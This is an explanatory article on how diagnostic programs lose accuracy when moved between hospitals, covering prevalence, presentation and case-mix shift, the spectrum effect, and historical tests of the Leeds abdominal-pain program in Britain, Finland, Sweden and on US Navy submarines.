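Where access to reliable tests is poor, hospital records can make a disease look more common than it is. Of the 870 Tanzanian fever patients, 528 were admitted with a diagnosis of malaria, but only 14 of the 870 had a fever caused by malaria. In DR Congo, doctors classified 98% of unexplained fevers as suspected typhoid or paratyphoid, based on symptoms and the Widal test, an antibody test that cannot settle the diagnosis. Anyone comparing hospital registers would conclude that typhoid was very common there, but that conclusion could easily be wrong.

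Better tests do not always agree with each other either. *Dengue and Other Common Causes of Acute Febrile Illness in Asia* reports on 1,500 children in five countries. A test for a viral protein put the rate of dengue at 3.4 cases per 100 children per year, and antibody tests put it at 7.3. The leptospirosis results from FIEBRE show how much can depend on this choice:

| | Antibodies rose at least fourfold between two samples | PCR positive | Confirmed by any method |
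|---|---|---|---|
| Laos | 68 of 976 (7.0%) | 14 of 1,851 (0.8%) | 88 of 1,923 (4.6%) |
| Zimbabwe | 9 of 1,137 (0.8%) | 12 of 1,700 (0.7%) | 22 of 1,864 (1.2%) |
| Malawi | 10 of 1,355 (0.7%) | 6 of 1,602 (0.4%) | 17 of 1,749 (1.0%) |
| Mozambique | 2 of 1,214 (0.2%) | 6 of 2,120 (0.3%) | 7 of 2,173 (0.3%) |

Leptospirosis was almost nine times as common among fever patients in Laos as in Zimbabwe when measured by the antibody test, but almost equally common in the two countries when measured by PCR, which needs a single blood sample.

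The table also shows the effect of missing data. The antibody test needs a second sample about four weeks after the first, and only 51% of the Lao patients had both, compared with 64% at the African sites. The missing samples made leptospirosis look rarer in Laos than it was. The overall figures show a gap of about fourteenfold between Laos and Mozambique, but among patients with both samples it is more than fortyfold, so correcting this artefact makes the geographical difference larger.

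Even when countries use the same test, their case counts can differ because they define a case differently. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two ways of estimating a country's malaria cases. One starts from clinic reports and counts every fever in a person with the parasite. The other starts from surveys of infection and counts only the fevers that the parasite causes, so it gives lower totals. Much of Asia and the Americas used the clinic method and many African countries used the survey method, so international comparisons mixed the two definitions. But this cannot explain Africa's share of the world's malaria, because using the broader definition everywhere would increase that share.

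A stricter approach is to test healthy people as well. *Multicountry surveillance study of acute febrile disease of unknown cause* (Belarbi, Vietor and colleagues, 2025) compared 6,100 patients with unexplained fevers in Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire and South Africa with 1,455 healthy controls. If a microbe is just as common in the controls, finding it in a patient is weak evidence that it caused the fever. The study used a wide range of tests but detected no pathogen in 65% of the patients. Percentages for the causes of fever in such places therefore depend on how these patients are counted. A hospital that records a best guess for each of them will report quite different figures from one that records "unknown".

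Labelling may also explain some of the difference in abdominal pain between Nepal and Britain. Samal and colleagues list 122 of their 215 patients in Nepal, or 57%, under acid peptic disease or acute gastritis (the paper prints 48.6%). They have no category for non-specific pain, which accounted for 54% of patients in the British emergency-department series. Many of the Nepalese patients would probably have been labelled as having non-specific pain in Britain, though Nepal may also have more gastritis.

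#### Words and measurements

Hasman reports that doctors at different locations also interpreted the terms on the Leeds form differently. This could change the symptom frequencies, and he warns that using the program could even become dangerous. For example, doctors might differ over guarding, the tensing of the abdominal muscles when a doctor presses on them. The doctors who supplied the original cases might have ticked it only when the muscles stayed tense, while doctors at a new hospital tick it whenever a patient flinches. The program would then treat nervous patients as if their muscles had stayed tense and push their diagnoses towards diseases that need an operation, and the printout would not show the mistake. A new hospital needed a good deal of extra work, including training clinicians, before it could make the best use of the program.

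Differences in measurements can also be artefacts. In the analysis by Lal and colleagues, the median breathing rate was 22 breaths a minute in Laos and Malawi, and 20 in Mozambique and Zimbabwe. qSOFA, a common severity score, gives a point for 22 or more, so at least half of the patients in Laos and Malawi got that point, compared with at most a quarter in the other two countries. The patients in Laos and Malawi may really have breathed faster, but if nurses count for half a minute and double the result, one extra breath raises the recorded rate from 20 to 22.

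Missing data can also distort the figures. Regulators did not allow FIEBRE to test for HIV in Laos, so the figure of under 1% comes from patients' own reports, and patients who had HIV without knowing it appear as negative. The Romanian study had to exclude 476 of its 2,724 patients because their records lacked the form of the disease and its treatment. If these gaps were more common in some regions than in others, the comparison between regions would be less reliable.

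### What a common protocol can remove

Standard definitions deal with some of these problems much better than others.

| Source of the difference | What a common protocol can do | What may still differ in everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Referral and care-seeking | Record how each patient arrived | Who comes, and who stays at home |
| Tests | Give every patient the same tests | The tests each hospital can afford |
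| Case definitions | Set one rule for each diagnosis | Doctors' habits, unless they adopt the rule |
| Clinical terms | Define each term and train the doctors | Translations, and staff without the training |
| Missing data | Set the same follow-up for everyone | How many patients return |

A good protocol can ensure that the remaining differences between places reflect the patients' age, immunity and other diseases, and the local strains, rather than differences in method. FIEBRE came fairly close to this for leptospirosis, since every site used the same definition and one reference laboratory in Paris did the antibody tests. Those tests still showed a large gap between Laos and the African sites, though the PCR results leave its size in doubt. Such evidence, along with the differences in age and HIV, makes it hard to maintain that only the records differ. That claim is much more plausible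 for the labels in hospital registers.

As with the OMGE figures, a difference causes problems for a diagnostic program whether it is real or only in the records. If doctors at a new hospital use "guarding" to mean something different, the percentages in the program's table are wrong there, just as they would be if the patients' muscles behaved differently.

A program trained on the false labels in the Tanzanian admission diagnoses would attribute 61% of fevers to malaria, when the true figure was under 2%. It could look very accurate when tested against the same hospital's admission diagnoses, because it would have learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes. It would appear to fail at a hospital with reliable tests, even if the patients were exactly the same.

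The remedy depends on whether a difference is real or an artefact. Training can bring doctors' use of a term into line with the program's, as Hasman describes, and a better test can correct the labels. Neither changes who comes to the hospital or what they have, so if those differ, the program's numbers have to change.

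## How does a difference in prevalence or presentation change a diagnosis?

A patient comes to hospital with abdominal pain, and the doctor records a set of findings that is three times as common in appendicitis as in the other causes of such pain. Before the doctor takes those findings into account, the chance of appendicitis depends on where the hospital is. In the European databases it was 16.8% in the six German surgical departments ("home" from here on) and 40.5% in central and eastern Europe ("abroad"). Bayes' theorem in odds form, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio (here 3), therefore gives the same patient different odds of appendicitis in the two places.

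| | Home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 16.8% | 40.5% |
| Prior odds | 0.202 | 0.681 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 3 |
| Posterior odds | 0.606 | 2.042 |
| Posterior probability | 38% | 67% |

If surgeons operate when the probability of appendicitis is above 50%, they should hold off on surgery for patients with these findings at home but operate on such patients abroad. A program built at home and used abroad unchanged would give every patient with these findings a 38% probability, although two-thirds of such patients there have appendicitis.

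A difference in prevalence matters more when the patient is close to the threshold for acting. A surgeon who fears a burst appendix more than a needless operation might operate at a probability of 30%, and would then operate in both places. Very strong findings also make the prior less important. With a likelihood ratio of 30, the probabilities in the two places are 86% and 95%. But near the threshold, a difference of a few percentage points in the prior is enough to change the decision. With a likelihood ratio of 3, the posterior probability passes 50% when the prior passes 25%. The 14 German centres, at 22.7%, are just below that prior, and the worldwide sample, at 28.1%, is just above it.

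A change in prevalence can change the decision that the same findings support. Spicer (1980), in *Test reduction*, used records from Northwick Park Hospital in London to sort patients with acute abdominal pain into eight groups by whether the pain was severe or moderate, whether it was getting better or worse, and whether the patient had guarding. About 60% of the patients needed admission, and with that prior Bayes' theorem favours admission for six of the eight groups. Spicer advised readers to repeat the calculation with other priors. If only 10% of patients needed admission, the theorem would favour it for only two of those six groups. For a patient with guarding and moderate, improving pain, the probability of needing admission would fall from 87% to 34%.

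### When the findings differ too

Suppose the likelihood ratio of 3 came from findings that occur in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of other patients at home, but in 45% and 30% abroad. (These four percentages are invented.) The first figure could be lower abroad because a larger share of the patients are children, who often lack the classic symptoms, and the second could be higher because doctors there tick "guarding" too readily. The likelihood ratio abroad is 45/30, or 1.5, and the true probability of appendicitis is about 51%. A system that used the correct prior for the new hospital but the old likelihood ratio would still report 67%.

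Counting patients shows how hard this error is to notice. Of 1,000 patients abroad, 405 have appendicitis and 595 do not.

| Patients abroad with the findings | If presentation were the same as at home | With the presentation abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 243 | 182 |
| Other causes | 119 | 179 |
| Total | 362 | 361 |
| Share with appendicitis | 67% | 51% |

A hospital that only counted how many patients had the findings would get 36% either way. It would need the final diagnoses to discover that the findings were weaker evidence of disease there. Medical images pose the same difficulty. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a change in the images can alter a system's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence.

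Correcting only the prior has mixed results. For patients abroad with the findings, it raises the program's probability from 38%, which is 13 points too low, to 67%, which is 17 points too high. For those without the findings, it raises the probability from 9% to 25%, closer to the true 35%. Most patients abroad lack the findings, so the program's probabilities become more accurate overall, but they become less accurate for the patients most likely to have an operation.

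### Defining the shifts

Let Y be the disease and X the patient's findings. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

The first line is prevalence times presentation. In the second line, P(X) is how often each set of findings occurs, whatever the cause, and P(Y | X) is the probability of the disease given those findings, which a diagnostic system estimates.

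In a *prevalence shift*, which machine-learning researchers call label shift, the frequency of a disease, P(Y), changes, but the frequency of symptoms among people who have it, P(X | Y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) justifies this second condition by noting that diseases cause symptoms. In a pneumonia epidemic, a larger share of people who cough have pneumonia, but pneumonia need not cause coughing more often than before.

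In a *presentation shift*, P(X | Y) changes and, in the pure case, P(Y) does not. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) divides these shifts into two kinds. In a "manifestation shift", the disease takes a different form in the body, and in an "acquisition shift", a different scanner or protocol records the same anatomy differently. Differences in how doctors use the word "guarding" are closer to an acquisition shift.

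In a *case-mix shift*, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. Referral can cause this kind of shift. Suppose 1,000 people with the home pattern of disease see their family doctors, who refer everyone with the findings to hospital but only a quarter of those without them.

| | Before referral | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis, findings present | 101 | 101 |
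| Appendicitis, findings absent | 67 | 17 |
| Other causes, findings present | 166 | 166 |
| Other causes, findings absent | 666 | 166 |
| Prevalence of appendicitis | 17% | 26% |
| Sensitivity of the findings | 60% | 86% |
| Specificity of the findings | 80% | 50% |
| Probability of appendicitis if findings present | 38% | 38% |

Prevalence, sensitivity and specificity have all changed, but the original program would still be right for every patient. If someone noticed the higher prevalence and changed the prior to 26% but kept the likelihood ratio of 3, the program would print 51% instead of the correct 38%. The original program would still be right only because the family doctors selected patients on the same findings that it uses. If they also relied on something the program never receives, such as how ill the patient looked, the probability of disease given the findings would change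 too.

The three definitions differ in what they hold fixed, and so in what they do to a system that was accurate at home:

| Type of shift | What stays fixed | Sensitivity and specificity | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How often findings occur in each disease | Unchanged | Lost |
| Presentation | How common each disease is | Usually change | Usually lost |
| Case-mix (covariate) | Probability of disease given the findings | Usually change | Kept, if it was perfect |

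Researchers do not use these names consistently. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences between scanners as a common source of covariate shift. But covariate shift requires that the same image still indicate the same probability of cancer, which may not be true if a new scanner makes tumours look fainter. Castro and colleagues' separate category avoids this problem. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) uses "case-mix shift" for a change in whichever variable is the cause. In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings, so a case-mix shift in this sense is a prevalence shift.

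### Why discrimination can survive when calibration does not

If presentation is the same in both places, every patient's odds of appendicitis are about 3.4 times as high abroad as at home (0.681/0.202). Because this factor is the same for every patient, their ranking by odds does not change.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. In the example, the AUC is 0.70 at home and stays at 0.70 abroad after a pure prevalence shift, because each comparison takes one patient from each group, so the sizes of the groups don't matter. Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that if the findings keep the same distribution within each disease, so do a fixed program's outputs, because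 the outputs depend on the disease only through the findings. When the presentation shifts as well, the AUC falls to 0.575, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

A change in prevalence does make the predicted probabilities inaccurate. After the prevalence shift alone, when the unchanged program predicts a 38% chance of disease, the patient has it 67% of the time, and when it predicts 9%, the patient has it 25% of the time. Any fixed cut-off on the predicted probability then corresponds to a different risk than intended, even though the program ranks patients as well as before.

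Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, MRI scans and endoscopy. They trained a neural network for each task and tested it on sets of images in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration generally got worse as the proportions moved away from those of the original test set. Cut-offs tuned on the original data no longer gave the best decisions, but the AUC was unaffected. The researchers created each shift by drawing different numbers of images from the same collection, so presentation stayed the same. The networks behaved as the theory predicts, but the experiment doesn't measure how often two real hospitals differ in prevalence alone.

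van Amsterdam looked for the pattern in published studies of cardiovascular prediction models. The comparison was between diagnosis and prognosis, the prediction of future events from causes such as age and cholesterol. For prognosis, a change of hospital should act mainly as a case-mix shift, which alters discrimination. For diagnosis it should act mainly as a prevalence shift, which does not. Across 1,170 tests of existing models on new patients, the relative change in AUC did vary more for prognostic models, with about 8.2 times the variance. That fits the theory, but only 16 of the tests involved diagnostic models, and the data contained no usable measure of calibration.

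If the theory holds, a diagnostic system that keeps both its discrimination and its calibration in a new hospital is less reassuring than is commonly thought, because the new patients may simply resemble the earlier ones. Van Amsterdam regards stable discrimination with changed calibration as the stronger sign of robustness, because the change in calibration shows that the hospitals differed.

Many systems also use both causes and effects of disease as inputs. The Leeds form included age and sex, which affect the risk of a disease, and tenderness, which the disease produces. At a hospital with younger patients, there could therefore be a case-mix shift in the causes and a prevalence shift in the effects, and neither of the results for a single kind of shift would apply.

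### Choosing among several diseases

A program like the one from Leeds has to rank diseases for one patient, and a prevalence shift can change that ranking. Suppose non-specific pain accounts for 55% of patients at home and 35% abroad, and that the findings occur in 20% of patients with anything other than appendicitis. Multiplying each prior by the frequency of the findings gives each disease's score:

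| | Score at home | Score abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 16.8% × 60% = 10.1% | 40.5% × 60% = 24.3% |
| Non-specific pain | 55.0% × 20% = 11.0% | 35.0% × 20% = 7.0% |
| Everything else | 28.2% × 20% = 5.6% | 24.5% × 20% = 4.9% |

Non-specific pain narrowly ranks first at home, but appendicitis ranks first by a wide margin abroad. A program that kept its home priors abroad would still rank non-specific pain first. The order changes because the score for appendicitis rises by a factor of 2.4 while the score for non-specific pain falls by more than a third. For this reason, Godau and colleagues call the usual rule of picking the class with the highest score "highly sensitive to prevalence shifts."

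A fall in accuracy is a poor guide to its cause. The Leeds program's accuracy of 91.8% could fall at another hospital because its priors didn't match how common each disease was there, even if each symptom was as common in each disease as it was in Leeds.

### How errors multiply

So far the example has treated the findings as a single item, but the program multiplies many separate frequencies. If each of five independent findings has a likelihood ratio that is 20% too high, the odds come out about 2.5 times too high (1.2⁵), and a true probability of 50% becomes 71%. With the same error in all 36 items on the Leeds form, the odds would be about 700 times too high, and the program would report a probability of 88% for a patient whose true probability is 1%.

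That is the worst case, since it requires every error to be in the same direction. If each ratio were equally likely to be too high or too low by about that much, most of the errors would cancel, and the final odds would typically be wrong by a factor of about three. But the errors may well share a cause. Patients who arrive late could have stronger signs of every kind, and a doctor who ticks one box readily will probably tick others readily too. If a finding becomes more common by the same proportion in every disease, the likelihood ratio for its presence stays the same, so it causes no error when it is present.

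An error in a diagnostic program can do no damage at the program's first hospital and appear only when the prevalence changes. Spicer's figures for three findings give an example. Among patients who needed admission, multiplying the separate frequencies of moderate pain, worsening pain and guarding gives 20.6% for the combination, compared with 18.3% observed. Among the others it gives 1.95%, compared with 2.9%. Each estimate is "quite close", as Spicer says, but together they give a likelihood ratio of 10.6 instead of 6.4. At Northwick Park's 60% prior, this hardly matters, because it raises the probability only from 91% to 94%. At a 10% prior, it raises the probability from 41% to 54%, which would be enough to reverse the decision.

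Ratios for rare combinations of findings are especially unreliable. Severe, worsening pain with guarding occurred in 13.8% of Spicer's patients who needed admission and 0.96% of those who did not, a ratio of 14. The published frequencies fit a group of 104 patients who did not need admission, so the 0.96% is probably one person. A second such patient in that group would have roughly halved the ratio.

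### The spectrum effect

Sensitivity and specificity are often not fixed properties of a test, because "appendicitis" and "not appendicitis" both cover a range of patients. The results for a pure prevalence shift rest on the assumption that they are fixed.

Suppose that at every hospital the findings occur in 80% of advanced cases of appendicitis, 40% of early cases, 50% of patients with bowel infections and 10% of patients with other causes of pain. At a hospital where half the appendicitis cases are advanced, the sensitivity is 60%. At a second hospital, where one in eight is advanced, it is 45%. Bowel infections make up a quarter of the patients without appendicitis at the first hospital and half at the second, so the findings occur in 20% of those patients at the first and 30% at the second. These are the same figures as in the presentation shift above, and the likelihood ratio again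 falls from 3 to 1.5, although each stage of appendicitis and every other disease presents the same way at both hospitals.

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a test can look falsely good, both for confirming a disease and for ruling it out, if researchers try it on too narrow a range of patients with and without the disease. The easiest way to make this mistake is to compare obviously ill patients with healthy people, since almost any test will separate them. They also warned that accuracy will look too high if the person reading the test knows the diagnosis, or if the person making the diagnosis knows the test result. Their two examples were carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for bowel cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Early enthusiasm for both tests had turned to disappointment, which they thought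 better-designed studies might have prevented.

The differences can be large even within one disease. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease in which a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 3.8 in people with a systolic blood pressure above 140 and 17.0 in people with a lower one. If a patient's prior probability of disease is 20%, a positive result raises it to 49% in the first group and 81% in the second.

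The same article cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of test accuracy. About one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Overall, sensitivity followed no clear pattern, but specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. In the example, the 23.7-point difference in prevalence between home and abroad would mean a fall in specificity of roughly 2 to 12 points, a range that includes the invented drop from 80% to 70%.

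A much larger analysis, *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023), did find that sensitivity rises with prevalence and specificity falls. It examined 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses and, within each meta-analysis, compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds that a test would detect a true case were 1.47 times as high, and the odds that it would correctly clear a person without the disease were 0.47 times as high.

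Higher prevalence cannot cause this by itself, since adding more patients of the same kind changes neither sensitivity nor specificity. Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence is partly a stand-in for severity. Specialist clinics tend to see both more cases of a disease and more severe ones, which are easier to detect. Referral can also have this effect. In the example above, the family doctors selected people who looked as if they had appendicitis, which raised the sensitivity from 60% to 86% and lowered the specificity from 80% to 50%. Some of the association may be an artefact of mistakes in the reference test that settles the final diagnosis, which can distort the other test's measured accuracy by an amount that depends on prevalence. Studies can also use different cut-offs for a positive result.

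Applying Murad and colleagues' odds ratios to the example gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Sensitivity would rise from 60% to 69% and specificity would fall from 80% to 65%, so the likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to about 2. This change is milder than the invented one, partly because sensitivity rises instead of falling. With the prior of 40.5%, the probability of appendicitis would be 57%. A program with the right prior and the old likelihood ratio would give 67%, ten points too high. A hospital with a very different prevalence therefore has reason to check the program's symptom frequencies as well as its priors.

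## What happened when the early abdominal-pain programs were moved?

The first move was to another part of the same hospital. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain*, de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues (1972) reported 91.8% accuracy for patients already admitted to a surgical ward in Leeds. In *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) tested the Bayesian system from de Dombal's group one stage earlier, on people arriving at the General Infirmary's emergency department.

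Over 13 months, 1,537 people came in with apparent acute abdominal pain. The researchers excluded 341 who turned out to have had pain for more than a week, pain incidental to another condition, or no pain. For the remaining 1,196, the doctors recorded their findings on a structured sheet and made a diagnosis, and then the computer made its own. The doctors received regular feedback on the accuracy of both. Among patients with surgical disorders, the computer was right 69.9% of the time. The doctors were right 61% of the time, up from 40% before the study.

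That is a drop of 22 points from the ward. The drop may be larger, because "surgical disorders" may leave out non-specific pain, and on the ward the program had correctly diagnosed 97% of the patients who had one of its six surgical diseases (143 of 147). Both results come from one hospital within a few years, so differences between cities or countries cannot explain the drop. Luck in the first trial is also an unlikely explanation, because the program's accuracy was still 91.5% when the ward trial closed in August 1972, after 552 patients.

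Differences in the patients and the doctors are more likely explanations. By the time someone reaches a surgical ward, at least one doctor has decided that the pain looks serious, and the signs have often become clearer over a few more hours. Emergency departments also see people who will go home the same day. The doctors there were also less accurate before the study, with 40% of surgical cases right, while the registrars on the ward had been right in 77.0% of all cases. Part of that gap must come from harder cases, but a program also has poorer information when its findings come from less experienced doctors, even if its percentages are correct for the hospital.

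### Other British hospitals

The group had more success with a related program for dyspepsia, or persistent indigestion. *Transfer of computer-aided diagnosis of dyspepsia from one geographical area to another* (Horrocks, Lambert and colleagues, 1976) reports a test of the program in Airedale, 25 miles from Leeds. The researchers interviewed 165 patients immediately before an endoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the stomach through a flexible tube, and the computer compared each with 360 patients from Leeds. It correctly predicted 83% of the abnormalities that the endoscopies found, including 19 of 22 stomach cancers. The researchers concluded that the program had lost little accuracy in the move.

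A test in Bristol, about 200 miles away, also used data from the same 360 Leeds patients. The computer was right in 63 of 86 cases (73%) and found 14 of 18 stomach cancers. Samples this small could hide a moderate loss of accuracy, since the margin of error on the Bristol figure is about nine points either way. The results were still good, perhaps partly because the dyspepsia program worked from the patient's own account, so nobody had to judge whether a muscle was tense.

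The largest test of the abdominal-pain program was a trial in eight English hospitals, from the north-east to the south coast. It followed 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*). The program now compared each new patient with OMGE's pooled records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries instead of relying on Leeds patients. The trial was not fully independent of the program's builders, since de Dombal was one of the investigators and his group analysed the data.

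The researchers compared 4,075 patients seen before the computers arrived with 12,662 seen afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, made the correct diagnosis in 45.6% of cases in the first period and 65.3% in the second. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before the operation fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. The program's first choice was correct in 3,911 of 5,739 cases, or 68.2%.

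The doctors' improvement is good evidence that installing the system helped, but weaker evidence that the program's percentages suited the new patients, because the hospitals received more than the program. In four of the hospitals, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups that received different kinds of help.

| What the doctors had | Accuracy of the first diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No help (before the trial) | 45.7% |
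| Structured form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and feedback on their own results | 68% or more |

The form alone raised accuracy by 11 points, and the computer added about eight more. Some of the overall gain came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. Before the trial they recorded none for 14% of patients, which counted as an error, and during the trial this fell to 2%. Among patients who did get a diagnosis, accuracy still rose from a little over half to about two-thirds.

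#### Why 68% and not 92%?

The program itself was right 24 percentage points less often than on the Leeds ward. A different mixture of diseases can account for some of this drop. In the British emergency-department series that Liu and colleagues reproduce, 11.6% of patients had something other than the program's seven original diagnoses, compared with 2.6% in the ward trial. If the program still offered only those seven and recognised each as often as it had on the ward, it would be right about 83% of the time with the emergency department's mixture of patients. The mixture would then explain about nine of the 24 points, almost entirely because of diseases missing from the list.

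The other 15 points must come mainly from the findings. Either the patients' signs were less clear, or the doctors recorded them less reliably, or the pooled percentages did not fit British patients. Adams and colleagues point to the doctors, since the original trial used registrars and theirs used more junior staff. The earlier result from the Leeds emergency department supports their explanation, because the program scored about the same there, 69.9%, even though the patients were local.

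Distance from Leeds seems to have mattered little. The doctors' accuracy improved in much the same way at the two Leeds hospitals, which supplied 41% of the patients, as at the other six. This comparison covers only the doctors' accuracy, and the program's could have varied more.

The 5,739 cases were also fewer than half of those in the test period. Doctors did not complete a form for every patient or run every form through the computer, sometimes because the diagnosis was obvious. When the researchers added the obvious cases, the program's accuracy rose to just over 70%. Nobody knows how accurate it would have been for patients whose doctors were too busy to fill in the form.

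#### Sutton's criticism

Three years later, the results from Scotland were much worse. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a Bayesian program called CAD-A on 6,962 cases of acute abdominal pain at three hospitals, chosen to represent a range of practice. The program was 48–59% accurate and an amended version was 56–62% accurate, compared with 65% for the clinicians at all three hospitals.

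| Where | Program | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds surgical ward | 91.8% | 77.0% (registrars) |
| Leeds emergency department, surgical disorders | 69.9% | 61% (with form and feedback) |
| Eight English hospitals | 68.2% | 65.3% (all in the test period) |
| Three Scottish hospitals | 48–59% | 65% |

The program's advantage shrinks from row to row and then disappears. The comparison is uneven, because the doctors differed in seniority and those in the second and third rows had help. Still, someone who knew only the ward trial would have expected too much of the program.

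The spread among hospitals within Scotland, a small country, is as informative as the low scores. The hospitals averaged more than 2,000 cases each, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point range. The clinicians coped with whatever differed between the hospitals, but the program, with its one fixed set of percentages, did not. Differences in referral or in how doctors recorded findings could produce this pattern even if the diseases themselves did not differ. The amended version had a range of only six points, so changing the program could remove some of the problem.

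Sutton's conclusion that systems based on Bayes' formula had "no useful role" in diagnosing acute abdominal pain is stronger than the figures support. A program less accurate than a doctor can still help if it catches mistakes the doctor would miss, and in the English trial, doctors with a form and a computer did better than those with only a form.

The simple Bayes formula was probably not the problem, either. *The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs* compared statistical methods with programs built from medical knowledge on 1,270 cases of abdominal pain that doctors thought might be gynaecological. Allowing for links between symptoms did not significantly improve accuracy over the simple Bayes method. All the cases came from one database, so the comparison did not test how the programs perform when moved, but the simple method had also worked on the Leeds ward.

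In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review from the same year, Sutton (1989) also accused the wider field of poor trial design, selective reporting and statistical naivety. Sutton accepted that patients did better after hospitals introduced the computer, but attributed most of the improvement to structured forms and some to feedback. The English trial partly supports this, since the form accounted for more than half of the combined gain from form and computer. But the computer added a further gain, which Sutton's review gives too little attention.

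Whether a hospital kept the program depended on more than its accuracy. Seven health districts in north-west England began trialling it in 1987, but only two were still using it routinely 12 months later. In *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, Clyma and Lancaster (1993) interviewed managers, consultants and clerical staff to find out why, and blamed a lack of support from consultants, the negative attitude of junior doctors and too little clerical help. Hasman adds that the desktop version took five minutes per patient, far too long for a doctor who saw 15 to 20 patients a day.

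### Finland, Sweden and the US Navy

A Finnish study gave the clearest sign that a disease itself might look different abroad. In *Presentation and diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in Finland* (1983), Ikonen, Rokkanen and colleagues compared 326 patients at a hospital in Tampere with patients in England and Norway and with OMGE's worldwide series. They then had the computer diagnose the Finnish patients using the British and worldwide figures.

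The mixture of diseases was very similar to that in the other countries. The program diagnosed appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation and non-specific pain roughly as well as the clinicians who had treated the same patients. For small-bowel obstruction, a blockage of the small intestine, it was right in only 22% of cases, compared with 73% for the clinicians. The program had recognised 16 of 17 such patients on the Leeds ward.

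Ikonen and colleagues concluded that the first three conditions look the same in Finland as elsewhere, but that bowel obstruction looks unusual in Scandinavia. The pattern of errors supports this conclusion. Careless recording would probably have damaged the diagnosis of appendicitis too, and the priors were not far wrong, since diseases occurred in similar proportions. A real difference is also medically plausible, because a hernia, a twisted bowel or scar tissue from an earlier operation can all cause an obstruction, and a different mix of causes would produce a different mix of symptoms.

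The small number of patients makes the conclusion less secure. If obstruction was as common in Tampere as in the worldwide sample, about 13 of the 326 patients had it, and the gap between the computer and the clinicians amounts to about seven people. The clinicians may also have used X-rays or other information that the computer did not have. Results from one hospital cannot be generalized to Scandinavia, but they show how a respectable overall accuracy can hide a failure on one disease. Obstruction is uncommon, so getting most cases wrong would lower overall accuracy by only about three percentage points.

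A Swedish test came closer to isolating the effect of the numbers. Researchers took a dyspepsia system from Glasgow, in which patients answer questions put to them by a computer, had the questions carefully translated, and used it on 467 patients at a Swedish hospital. Several clues to peptic ulcer (an open sore in the stomach or the first part of the intestine) were as informative in Sweden as in Britain, including frequent night pain, smoking, a family history of ulcers and being male. Other symptoms that were informative in Britain were not informative in Sweden.

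The system diagnosed the Swedish patients poorly with the British figures, but the results were promising with figures from the Swedish patients themselves. Both tests used the same patients, answers and method of calculation, so a change in the doctors or in the difficulty of the cases cannot explain the improvement. However, the second test checked the system on the same patients who had supplied its figures, which makes any system look better than it is. Some of the gain would have disappeared with new Swedish patients. Translation may also have changed the meaning of some questions, which would make the percentages differ even if ulcers felt the same in both countries.

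#### Submarines

The US Navy wanted to adapt the Leeds system for its submarines, which carried no doctor. A hospital corpsman, an enlisted paramedic, had to decide whether a sailor with abdominal pain needed evacuation. In *Adaptation Of A Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Program For Use By Hospital Corpsmen*, Henderson, Ryack and colleagues (1978) reported a test in a Navy hospital's emergency room. They found that corpsmen with proper training and a modified Leeds system diagnosed abdominal pain as well as surgical residents did.

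According to the user's manual *ABDX* (Southerland and Fisherkeller, 1987), de Dombal supplied the Navy with a database of almost 1,000 patients who resembled submariners in age and medical condition, so the Navy did not have to assume that figures from the general public would suit them. The program's six possible diagnoses were non-specific pain and the five most common causes of acute abdominal pain that required evacuation.

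Sea trials began in July 1982 on 103 submarines. A random half of the corpsmen had the program and the other half had only the data sheet. After 15 months, the laboratory in charge had 30 reports. Sick-call logs showed that corpsmen had left 80–90% of cases unreported, mainly because of the paperwork. Osborne (1983), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Program for Acute Abdominal Pain*, lists 26 fully documented cases, including the computer's diagnoses for submarines that did not have the program. By that list, the computer was right in 19 and the corpsmen were also right in 19. (Osborne's summary credits the computer with 21, but the individual cases do not add up to that.)

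Four of the computer's seven errors were in sailors whose disease was not among the six choices. One of these sailors had a bleeding ulcer. The computer gave a probability of more than 95% for non-specific pain, which the program defines as not dangerous. The corpsman also thought the abdomen seemed harmless, but recognised that vomiting blood was serious and recommended evacuating the sailor, who needed several units of blood.

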